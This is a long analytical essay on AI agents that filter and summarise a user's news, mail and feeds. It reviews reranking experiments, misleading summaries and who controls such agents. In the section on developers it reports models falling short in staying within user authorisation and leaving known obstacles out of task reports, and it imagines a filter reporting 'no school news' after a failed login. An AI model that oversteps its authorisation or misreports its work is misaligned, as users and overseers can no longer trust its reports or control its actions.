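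To test the ratings, five people labelled 30 posts for each of 12 values. The model agreed with them on whether a value was present 81% of the time, and its ratings were about as close to the average human rating as a single person's were. This is a respectable result, because people disagree a good deal about whether a post expresses a value like "Restraint". But participants with the full library used about half of the 78 values, so at that error rate the model would misjudge about seven of them in every post. Some of those errors would cancel out when the ratings are added up, but others would move a post well up or down the feed.

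In the first of two studies of the extension, Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried it on their own feeds, starting with one of the six lists of values and then moving to the full library. Ten preferred the full library. Many said they felt more in control, and some became more aware of which values their feeds reflected. One participant saw a lot of political posts after the first reranking, worked out which choices might have caused this, and saw a big difference after changing them. Everyone used the full library second, so some of the preference for it may have come from practice.

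In the second study, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes. The researchers gave 44 of them the full library and the others a single list. Participants reranked their feeds nearly seven times on average. Those with the full library made finer distinctions. For example, the average weight on "Equality" was 0.50 among people who had only the list containing it, and 0.07 among people with the full library, who could choose "Tolerance" or "Care, compassion, empathy" instead. People in the single-list groups wrote 84 comments naming a missing value, and the full library covered the value in 55 of them.

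These results are good evidence that people want many different things from a feed and will use detailed controls for at least ten minutes. They are much weaker evidence that the reranked feeds were better. Neither study had people compare a reranked feed with the original without knowing which was which, and neither followed them long enough to see whether they kept using the controls.

*Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) examines what makes such controls usable. Ten people tried three versions of a feed-building tool for Bluesky, each with more controls than the last. They used broad controls to set a direction, buttons on individual posts to refine the results, and filters to remove things. Extra controls didn't necessarily feel like extra work. Being able to check and repair the outcome mattered more than the number of controls. Both are easier with a reordered feed, where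 demoted posts remain available lower down, than with a six-line briefing.

### The argument for attention guardians

Kolluri and colleagues didn't need X's permission or a record of anyone's clicks. Lazar had argued in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) that language models would make this possible on a large scale. He proposed "attention guardians", agents that would choose what a person sees online and serve that person instead of a platform. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues developed the argument in detail in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2025).

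Any recommendation system has to represent the items, model the user and match the two. Today's platforms do all three by tracking behaviour. They work out what a post is like from who engages with it, and what a user is like by comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. This takes data from enormous numbers of people, so the biggest platforms make the best recommendations, which attract more people and produce more data. Independent companies that offer to rank a platform's posts have made little headway because the platforms won't share their data.

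A language model can instead read the post to find out what it is about, and ask the user what they want. According to Lazar, existing systems need a constant supply of new data from people, while language models rely on training data that already exists. If the quality of the ranking depends mainly on an already trained model, a small company or a single person could run a good filter. It could also gather posts from many sites into one feed, so nobody would have to stay on a platform just because their friends or colleagues post there.

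The argument assumes that a model can judge items by reading them, learn what people want by talking with them, and get the items without a platform's help.

Alexandria's ratings support the claim about reading, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o-mini. But a classifier may not measure what its name suggests. In a large experiment described below, researchers dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly picked out long comments, and one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive ones. Some useful facts also aren't in the text, such as whether hundreds of cooks tried a recipe and came back to it. Those facts come from people's behaviour, so an agent that doesn't use behavioural data will miss them unless people have written them down in reviews or replies.

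The evidence on talking with users is mixed. Interviews produced modestly better feeds in the study by Popowski and colleagues. In another experiment, agents that learned from people's choices usually matched them at least as well as agents that worked from stated preferences. Lazar and colleagues cite research in which written profiles predicted people's tastes about as well as a standard method based on many users' ratings. They concede that people may find it tiring to explain themselves to a filter, and offer no solution beyond careful design. Popowski's team found no significant burden or frustration, but their participants were paid to complete one interview. Only a small minority of users use the controls on existing platforms.

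Even if the premise is right, it shows only that a filter can work without surveillance. The agents on sale in late 2026 read their users' email, calendars and past conversations, which reveal more than clicks do. Lazar and colleagues recognise the danger and say that the more accurate a user model becomes, the more important it is that the user controls it.

The claim about platforms is the weakest of the three. Lazar himself expected the major platforms to restrict agents that browse on a user's behalf, and thought attention guardians would be most useful on networks built on open standards, such as Mastodon. The 2025 paper presents a more hopeful view, that agents could collect material even from sites that limit automated access. So far, the independent tools have worked mainly in desktop browsers, where an extension can alter a page after it arrives. People do most of their social media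 reading on phones, where the big platforms' apps generally don't allow this. Alexandria is also limited to reordering posts that X has already selected for engagement.

An agent needs an index of what exists to find posts beyond a platform's own selection, and whoever runs the index can leave things out. Lazar and colleagues reply that small local models could draw up a rough list for stronger ones to refine, and that even the operator of a single central index would have less power than today's platforms because it wouldn't also do the ranking. This is plausible for public articles and open networks, but it doesn't help with closed Facebook groups, which an agent can read only through its user's account and for as long as Facebook allows it.

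### Field experiments on reranked feeds

Two large experiments have used browser extensions to test how reranking affects people. In both, researchers chose the ranking without input from participants.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports two parallel experiments that changed the X feeds of American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. One experiment moved hostile posts down the feed, and the other inserted extra ones at random positions. Each had its own control group. After three days without changes, the reranking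 ran for a week.

An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the results for the 1,256 people who finished. They rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party afterwards | +2.11 degrees (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
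| Anger while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |
| Sadness while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −3.68 points | +4.38 points |

The researchers equated the changes in warmth, of about two degrees, with about three years of the long-term trend in American party hostility. The intervals around both estimates come close to zero, so the true changes could be much smaller. The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment. The researchers found no significant change in how much people used X, liked posts or shared them.

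About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. The demoted posts were still there for anyone who scrolled far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team took care not to remove anything because of concerns about censorship. Most people didn't notice a ranking change that altered how they felt, which is worrying for filtering agents because users would presumably be no better at noticing if an operator changed the weights for its own purposes.

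The reranking lasted only a week, and the experiment included only people who used X in a desktop browser and already saw some political posts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and made up the final sample. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of five rankings, which applied on all three platforms. They picked two of the rankings, and expert judges picked the other three in a competition among research teams.

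| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks and moral outrage | 0.042 standard deviations lower |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not significant |
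| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | 0.044 standard deviations lower |

These effects are tiny, since a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally vary. All five were in the same direction, and together they lowered the polarization measure by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled toward their own party. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with Piccardi's 2.11 degrees, which covers only warmth toward the other party.

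Time on the sites changed little. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Reranking a feed for a purpose other than engagement therefore doesn't always reduce the time people spend on the platform. The study found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news can be unpleasant and that these rankings may have pushed out posts people valued. Add News didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news, even though news made up as much as 15% of their feeds. An agent that adds council stories to Ruth's briefing because they are good for her could leave her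 a little less happy and no better informed.

Many people dropped out and only 3,739 completed the last survey, though dropout rates were similar across the rankings. Democrats and people who leaned Democratic made up 62% of the sample. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, so participants still saw ordinary feeds there, which probably made the effects smaller. Stray and colleagues also expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people would then post differently.

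Together, the two field experiments are good evidence that the order of a feed slightly affects how people feel about politics. They don't test whether people are better off with a ranking they chose themselves. Alexandria and the feed interviews let people choose, but only for minutes. People in both field experiments also still scrolled through the changed feeds themselves. A filtering agent that passes on only a handful of items removes much more, and can change what its user believes as well as how they feel.

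### What a good filter misses

Because the agent discards most items, even a small error rate matters. Suppose Ruth's agent receives 200 items a day, 4 of which matter to her, and it passes on 95% of those 4 and 5% of the rest. She then sees about 14 items a day, and about 10 of them don't matter to her.

| | Arrive each day | Passed on | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that matter | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
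| Other items | 196 | 9.8 | 186.2 |
| All items | 200 | 13.6 | 186.4 |

Ruth sees about 14 items a day instead of 200. On average, the agent withholds one item that matters every five days, or 73 a year. Any of them could be as important as the landlord's offer of a two-year lease.

She could look for important items the agent withheld by checking a random 20 of the withheld items each day, which is more reading than the briefing. Only one withheld item in 932 matters (186.4 ÷ 0.2), so she would find one about every 47 days. In that time, the agent would have withheld about nine that matter. Until she found one, her checks would suggest that the agent was making no mistakes. A log of withheld items sorted by score would help if most mistakes fell just below the threshold, but not if the agent had badly misread an item and scored it near the bottom.

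A 95% success rate may also be generous. The hate-speech filter that Gajewska and colleagues built caught 750 of the 752 comments that people had judged hateful, but it also hid 311 of the 950 they had judged acceptable. The researchers defend this balance by arguing that seeing harmful material usually hurts people more than losing some harmless material. With email, losing a wanted message usually does more harm than seeing an unwanted one. An agent that wrongly withheld items at the same rate as the hate-speech filter would withhold more than one of Ruth's four each day, on average.

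Ruth's own feedback can make the problem worse. Each morning she sees about ten items that don't matter, but she never sees the items that matter and were withheld, so nearly all her complaints will be about clutter. Suppose the agent responds by raising its threshold, so that it passes on 90% of what matters and 2% of the rest. Her briefing shrinks to seven or eight items, nearly half of which matter, compared with 28% before. The agent seems much better to Ruth, but it now withholds something that matters every two or three days.

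## How omission and rewording change what the user believes

Ruth misses a cheaper lease when the agent withholds the landlord's offer. If it withholds news reports, it can also leave her sure of something that the full set wouldn't support, even if every item in her briefing is accurate.

### A misleading briefing without a false statement

Suppose Ruth wants to know whether the council's budget plan will eliminate teaching jobs at her school. She initially gives this claim a 50% probability. Over a week, ten reports on the question arrive from independent sources. Each report is only weak evidence, because the probability that it supports the claim is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false.

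Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a clue should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(report, if the claim is true) ÷ P(report, if the claim is false)

At 50%, the odds are 1. Each supporting report multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Each opposing report multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds, which cancels one supporting report. This week's reports split five to five, so someone who read all ten would end at 50%.

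Ruth's agent passes on four supporting reports and one opposing report. If she treats these five as a fair sample, her odds become 1.5⁴ × 2/3 = 3.375, which is a probability of 3.375 ÷ 4.375, or 77%. She is now fairly confident, although the evidence was evenly split. Seeing only supporting reports, five of them, would have taken her to 88%, but she might have wondered why there were no opposing ones, whereas including one makes the briefing look balanced.

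An operator could choose such a mix to alarm Ruth, but an agent could also arrive at it without anyone intending it, by learning that she opens stories about threatened jobs and skips the reassuring ones.

### What changes when the user knows the selection rule

Suppose Ruth knows that ten reports came in, and that her agent sends four supporting reports and one opposing report whenever it has enough of each. From the same briefing, she can conclude only that between four and nine of the ten supported the claim. The chance of that is 94% if the claim is true and 62% if it is false. Her odds should rise to about 1.5 to 1, which is a belief of 60% instead of 77%.

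Across many such questions, she would get the four-to-one briefing 78% of the time. In the other 22%, the agent couldn't put one together, nearly always because too few reports supported the claim, and her belief should then fall to about 14% on average. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the 60% after a four-to-one briefing and the 14% without one average out to the 50% she started with.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, builds on the fact that if a person knows the rule that produces the messages and updates by Bayes' rule, their average belief after the messages must equal their belief before. A filter with a known rule therefore can't push the beliefs of a user who updates this way in one direction on average.

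A filter can change what the user does even when the user knows how it selects information. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be. A prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result truthfully. The prosecutor picks an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. Each of the 60 is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all, despite knowing how the investigation works and that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

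If the user doesn't know the rule, even the limit on average beliefs disappears. When the claim about teaching jobs is false, the agent can still assemble its four-to-one briefing 62% of the time, and each time it does, a trusting Ruth becomes 77% confident that the claim is true.

Users of a personal agent seldom know the rule it filters by, and the operator often couldn't state it either. What gets through depends on a language model's judgement, a threshold that changes with feedback, and notes about Ruth that the agent keeps rewriting. A newspaper's slant is the same for all its readers, so critics can describe it and readers can allow for it, but Ruth is the only reader of her briefing. She also can't see that ten reports arrived. Adding the line "ten reports, five on each side" would be enough to bring her back to 50%.

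### One-sided summaries of a balanced page

If Ruth could see all ten reports, a summary of them would add no evidence, so it shouldn't change her mind. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether real readers behave this way. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their main hypotheses in advance.

In April 2025, 2,004 American adults each looked at a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic listed the same twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. A control group of 396 people saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write the summary from the listed results and to emphasise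 only the benefits or only the harms, so it added no information to the page.

Participants then used six-point scales to answer questions about their attitude, their intentions and a related policy, such as restricting the sale of raw milk.

| Shift toward the summary's side, compared with no summary | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
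| Intentions | 0.15 points (not significant) | 0.35 points |
| Policy view | 0.06 points (not significant) | 0.34 points |

Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries of harms reliably shifted all three measures, but the difference between the two framings' effects was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that summaries of harms are more persuasive.

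Where a summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether there was one. Moving a summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.26 points. For summaries of benefits, the extra shift was 0.15 points and could have been due to chance. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

The summaries' effect on attitudes is about six times as large as the effects on polarization that Stray and colleagues found when they reranked people's feeds. The comparison exaggerates the summaries' relative influence, because Xu's team measured attitudes within minutes, and people probably hold firmer views about the opposing party than about artificial sweeteners. Participants also couldn't click on the results, whose web addresses were fictitious. Most real summaries are also less one-sided.

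In one respect, the experiment may understate the risk from a filtering agent, because its participants had the opposing results on the same page, while Ruth would have to look for hers. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI more. Someone who lets an agent do their reading is likely to trust AI, and needs the agent most on topics they know little about.

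### Whether people notice the influence

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in shopping and checked whether people recognised it. They showed 278 Americans four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product three times, first after reading its description, then after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally after reading the other. The researchers had edited Amazon's AI summaries by hand to make them clearly positive or negative.

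On a five-point scale, the summaries moved participants' attitudes 0.64 points in the expected direction on average. The summaries had much more influence when they came before the reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summaries and reviews disagreed, participants moved further toward the reviews.

Participants also ranked the sources by helpfulness. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases. By this measure, the summary was the stronger influence nearly twice as often as participants recognised.

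This evidence is suggestive at best, because Wang and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison in advance and asked about helpfulness rather than influence. A summary can sway a shopper even if the shopper is right that the reviews were more useful. But the result fits with the field experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which most people didn't notice that their feed had changed. An operator that asks users whether the agent has influenced them will probably get answers that understate its influence.

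### Errors

An agent can also mislead the user by mistake, when its summary contradicts the source. The summaries discussed so far were faithful to at least part of their material. Apple's notification summaries, which condense several iPhone alerts into a line or two, became the best-known case of such errors.

In December 2024, some iPhone users received a false AI-generated alert under the BBC's logo that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts with the same logo, one that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before it took place and one that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The programmer Simon Willison noted another on his blog, in which a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin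 Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). An agent can make a true headline false by omitting one detail, in this case the warrant.

The BBC complained in December. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple promised in January to make it clearer when AI had written a summary, which drew more criticism. Later that month, Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple italicized the remaining summaries and warned users of possible errors. Publishers can spot a false alert with their logo on it and complain, but nobody does this for summaries of private messages.

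The largest study of how AI handles news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then judged 2,709 answers.

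| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sources missing, wrong or not supporting the claim | 31% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% |
| Too little context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Judgements added and credited to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that referred to its content |
| At least one of these | 45% |

Some of the errors were about basic facts. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and one of those answers also gave the date he died. Of the answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations, including some that the assistant appeared to have made up.

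The 45% figure is a poor estimate of how often a filtering agent misleads its user in late 2026. The models tested are several generations old and were already improving. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, though the first round used paid versions of some assistants. The assistants also had to find their sources, while an agent that shortens an email already has the text. The journalists were also judging how a competitor for their audience had treated their own organisations' work.

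The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 produced similar results. A newer, narrower test was more favourable to chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions built on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and did better than ordinary search results. The AI summaries on search pages did worse than ordinary results but still disputed the stories more often than not.

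Errors are the easiest of these problems for a user to detect. Anyone who tapped the alert about Mangione could read that he was alive. But to detect an error this way, the user needs a link to the right source, and bad sourcing was the most common problem in the EBU and BBC study.

### Emphasis

An agent misleads by emphasis when its version is accurate but leaves out something that changes the meaning. One example in the EBU and BBC study is a ChatGPT answer about extreme weather events in 2024. Researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or about six in seven. ChatGPT left out the 29 and stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 events analysed, which suggests about one in nine. In another answer, Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate on China's exports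 but gave only one of the two opposing views.

How much an agent leaves out depends partly on how much its operator will spend. ChatEurope, a project by European media organisations, runs a chatbot that answers questions only from a curated collection of news articles. ChatEurope (2026) reports that the team began with the fastest model, found that its answers lacked details from the articles, and switched to a slower, more capable model, which improved quality markedly. An operator whose agent reads hundreds of items a day for each subscriber has a strong reason to choose the fast model.

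Emphasis can also differ between users. When Canada's French-language public broadcaster asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT said he had started one, mainly against Canada and Mexico. When a Belgian broadcaster asked Perplexity, it said he was starting one, mainly against the European Union. The assistants were different, and each had been asked to use local sources. But an agent with a detailed user model could give every story this kind of local angle, so two friends discussing the news would start from different ideas of what had happened.

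Ruth can detect an omission within an item, such as the landlord's two-year lease, by reading the full source, but this won't reveal a one-sided selection of items, because the reports that would have balanced the briefing aren't in it.

### Tone

An agent can also keep the facts but change the judgement, feeling or certainty expressed with them. ChatGPT wrote that, according to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs, though RTBF had used neither word. Perplexity changed a union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. The new wording means nearly the same thing but sounds much less angry.

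The certainty a report expresses matters most for the Bayesian calculation, because it affects how much weight a reader gives the report. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model estimated a 35% chance of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. In Gemini's version, the toll "could exceed 10,000", with no indication of how likely this was. The broadcasters complained that assistants rarely admitted to not knowing something. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of the study's 3,113 questions.

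An even tone can mislead too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues (2026) in which AI summaries of social media threads made polarized discussions look balanced to readers. Displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed made readers conform more to the majority. The count that would bring Ruth back to 50% could therefore make her conform to the majority when the reports split seven to three.

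In private messages, the tone may be the most important part. If the landlord's third reminder is furious and the agent reduces it to "the landlord would like an answer by Friday", Ruth has the right deadline but doesn't know she is about to lose his goodwill. The landlord's own agent may also have softened the message before he sent it.

Ruth can notice a change of tone in a single item if she opens the source and compares the wording carefully. She is much less likely to notice a slight lean across hundreds of items. Each substitution is defensible on its own, and after a few months she may think the agent's tone is how the news normally sounds.

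### How often people open the source

Reading the source seems to help. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, reviews changed people's minds even after they had formed a first impression from an AI summary. But most people don't read the source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a large international survey. Only 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, including many who don't get news from chatbots, so the rate among chatbot users must be higher. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a self-reported rate of one in four among ChatGPT users.

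Many people see no reason to check AI summaries. In a BBC survey published alongside the 2025 study, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

Checking also uses up the time the agent is supposed to save. If Ruth opened one or two items a day, she would catch some errors and missing details. But if she opened all five reports about teaching jobs, she would find that her agent had described each of them correctly, and she would still be at 77%.

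## Who trains, runs and pays for the agent

Ruth can't tell why her briefing had four reports on one side and only one on the other. The model may have learned in training to treat threatened jobs as bigger news than safe ones. The operator may have told it to put anything about the user's income first. A news app may have supplied only some of the reports, or Ruth's employer may have blocked others. Ruth may have caused the imbalance herself through the stories she opened. A different party controls each of these causes, and she can see the actions of only some of them.

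### Five layers of control

OpenAI, for example, both trains the model behind its dots and runs the agent, while other companies, employers and users each control part of it.

The developer's choices have the widest effect, because training affects what a model treats as important, which sources it trusts and how frankly it reports on its own work. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch, according to Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you*. On launch day, OpenAI explained why it would not release the next version, Astra 6.1. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it told them about its work, as ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2, although in its tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known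 obstacles when reporting on a task, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

That fault would be hard to spot in a filter. If an agent failed to log in to the school's website and then wrote "no school news today", Ruth would have no reason to look for herself. She can read that OpenAI has released a new model, but she can't see what the training changed. She may not know which model wrote a particular briefing, because a dot chooses among models itself.

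The operator writes the standing instructions and decides which tools and memory the agent has. OpenAI lets users write Custom Rules about what a dot may do on its own, but OpenAI's restrictions take priority. For example, no Custom Rule can lift the read-only limit on a dot without a task, though the dot may save private notes on what it reads, according to Search Engine Journal, which reviewed OpenAI's help pages in September.

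Ruth can read about that limit, and it protects her. An operator could also instruct the agent to prefer certain newspapers, and she would see only the resulting briefings. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before dots act. Such a check does little about omissions, because an agent that leaves out an email hasn't taken an action to stop. In December, OpenAI was also planning a view of what a dot is working on, is watching and has finished. Ruth could use it to confirm that her dot had gone through her mail, but she would need a list of withheld items to find out what it left out.

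Dots can use more than 4,000 apps through plugins, and each app's maker decides what the app returns to the agent. Suppose Ruth connects a property app and her agent asks it for two-bedroom flats. The maker could put landlords who pay for placement at the top of its results, and the agent would choose from that list. Ruth can review the app's permissions, but these govern what the app and the agent may do and don't show how the maker ranked the flats. Plugin permissions also apply across dots, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other work tools, so her new dot may have access to an app she connected for another purpose.

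An employer that administers the account can limit the filter's access to information. Dots are off by default in Enterprise workspaces, and an administrator who allows them can still switch off their cloud browser, network access or cloud computer separately. OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, also lists a control that lets a workspace exclude Outlook emails with chosen sensitivity labels. Suppose Ruth's school labels all correspondence about redundancies "confidential" and excludes that label. Her agent could then truthfully report that it had found nothing new about jobs, and she would have to open her mailbox to find the emails.

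Parents can also link a teenager's ChatGPT account to their own, manage its settings and receive safety notifications. OpenAI predicts users' ages and applies protections to accounts it classifies as teenagers', so a misclassified adult's settings could change. An adult who notices the change can verify their age with the company.

Ruth herself can set goals, connect or disconnect apps and write rules. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests telling a dot to interrupt only for a deadline, a timely decision or an agreed threshold, such as a price drop of at least 20%. The article also warns that a privacy instruction does not restrict a dot's access. A rule about medical emails depends on the model interpreting it correctly every time. Disconnecting the mailbox stops the dot from reading any new mail, but it also removes most of the reason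 to have a filter.

### What a dot remembers

Search Engine Journal reported in September that a dot keeps the memories it made from an app after the user disconnects that app, and that users could neither view nor edit those memories individually. In early December, users still couldn't delete individual memories. They could ask a dot not to use certain information, but they could clear what it had retained only by deleting the dot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

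Suppose Ruth's dot reads an email from a clinic and notes that she is worried about her heart. The test comes back clear, so she disconnects her mailbox and tells the dot to ignore the note. If articles about heart disease keep appearing in her briefing after the dot agrees, she can't tell whether the note is the cause. To be sure of removing it, she would have to delete the dot, including its useful notes about her lease and her son's school. Even then, any chats, files and memories that ChatGPT had saved separately would remain.

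OpenAI gives users of ordinary ChatGPT more control. They can open a memory summary, correct a passage in it or delete a saved memory. To remove a fact completely, they also have to delete the chat where they first mentioned it and any other copies. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. When a reply draws on personal context, ChatGPT may show which memory or chat it used. OpenAI acknowledges in Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) that these indicators don't always include everything that shaped the reply.

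In July 2025, Samir Ahmed, who then led OpenAI's personalization team, said that users could delete any memory and that the company wanted them to feel in control, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). Ahmed now leads the work on dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as "an extension of you". Users cannot yet delete a single memory from a dot, though they evidently can in ChatGPT, and OpenAI may add the option to dots. In 1995, Lanier said he would be completely satisfied if users could see and edit the profile, and a dot will not meet that condition unless OpenAI adds the option.

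### Why platform companies control most agents

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, give the most developed argument about who ought to control such software. They describe any intermediary along three dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- **Representative or go-between.** A representative acts for one party, as a lawyer should. A go-between moves back and forth between the parties, like a matchmaker.
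- **Whose interests it serves.** An intermediary can work for the people it connects, for itself or for somebody else. What matters here is how much of the value of a transaction it keeps.
- **Neutral or constitutive.** A neutral intermediary passes along whatever it receives. A constitutive one determines what the parties can do or say to each other.

Kapoor and colleagues classify today's platforms as constitutive, self-interested go-betweens. An online marketplace, for example, decides which products buyers see first and can prevent buyers and sellers from exchanging phone numbers and dealing directly. A platform agent would do the same across nearly everything a person does online, while an agent advocate would act as that person's representative.

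Even a loyal filter isn't neutral. Any agent that reduces 200 items to 14 determines much of what its user knows, even if it belongs to the user and makes no money for anyone else. Replacing a platform agent with an agent advocate changes whose purposes the filter serves, but an honest filter still makes errors and leaves things out.

Kapoor and colleagues expected platform agents to come first for several reasons. Platform companies dominate the digital economy and would risk losing that position if someone else's agent stood between them and their users. They have existing users to offer an agent to, who also supply feedback and examples of how people carry out tasks. They have spent billions on AI and want a return. They can buy or undercut small competitors. Newer companies such as OpenAI also have reason to become platforms themselves.

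The prediction about who would control personal agents has largely come true. Meta, Google and OpenAI all run them, and The Indian Express also lists Microsoft's Autopilot and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. This doesn't establish that each agent works against its users, because a company can profit from serving people well, and the definition of a platform agent covers purpose as well as control.

Kapoor and colleagues foresee harms that come mainly from combining a detailed user model with the power to act. They argue that ordinary targeted advertising works statistically, shifting the behaviour of a few people among millions and usually leaving any one person unharmed. An agent with a close friend's knowledge of its user could choose the moment and wording that would work on them. It could favour its operator's products, and the user would do less of the independent research that might reveal this.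 It could also enforce the operator's rules by refusing tasks or reporting what users do. It would control which news the user sees and how that news is presented.

### What agent advocates would change

An agent advocate could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could inspect its records. Kapoor and colleagues imagine it visiting a platform on the user's behalf and bringing back useful posts without tracking or advertisements. It could also create one group chat for friends who use different messaging services. Buyers and sellers could each have an agent instead of depending on a marketplace that serves its own interests. They would still need some service to find each other, but their agents could watch that service for unfair treatment and switch to another.

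One of their proposals would change how people pay for news. Suppose a newspaper charges 20 cents for its article about the council's budget. Ruth can't tell whether it's worth that until she has read it, and deciding takes more effort than 20 cents is worth. Her agent could read the article first and buy it only if it added something. Otherwise the agent would delete it, and the publisher could verify that the agent had kept no copy. Publishers could then earn money from single articles without requiring a subscription or selling Ruth's attention to advertisers.

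Kapoor and colleagues think this will happen only if governments and developers step in, and they propose three kinds of intervention.

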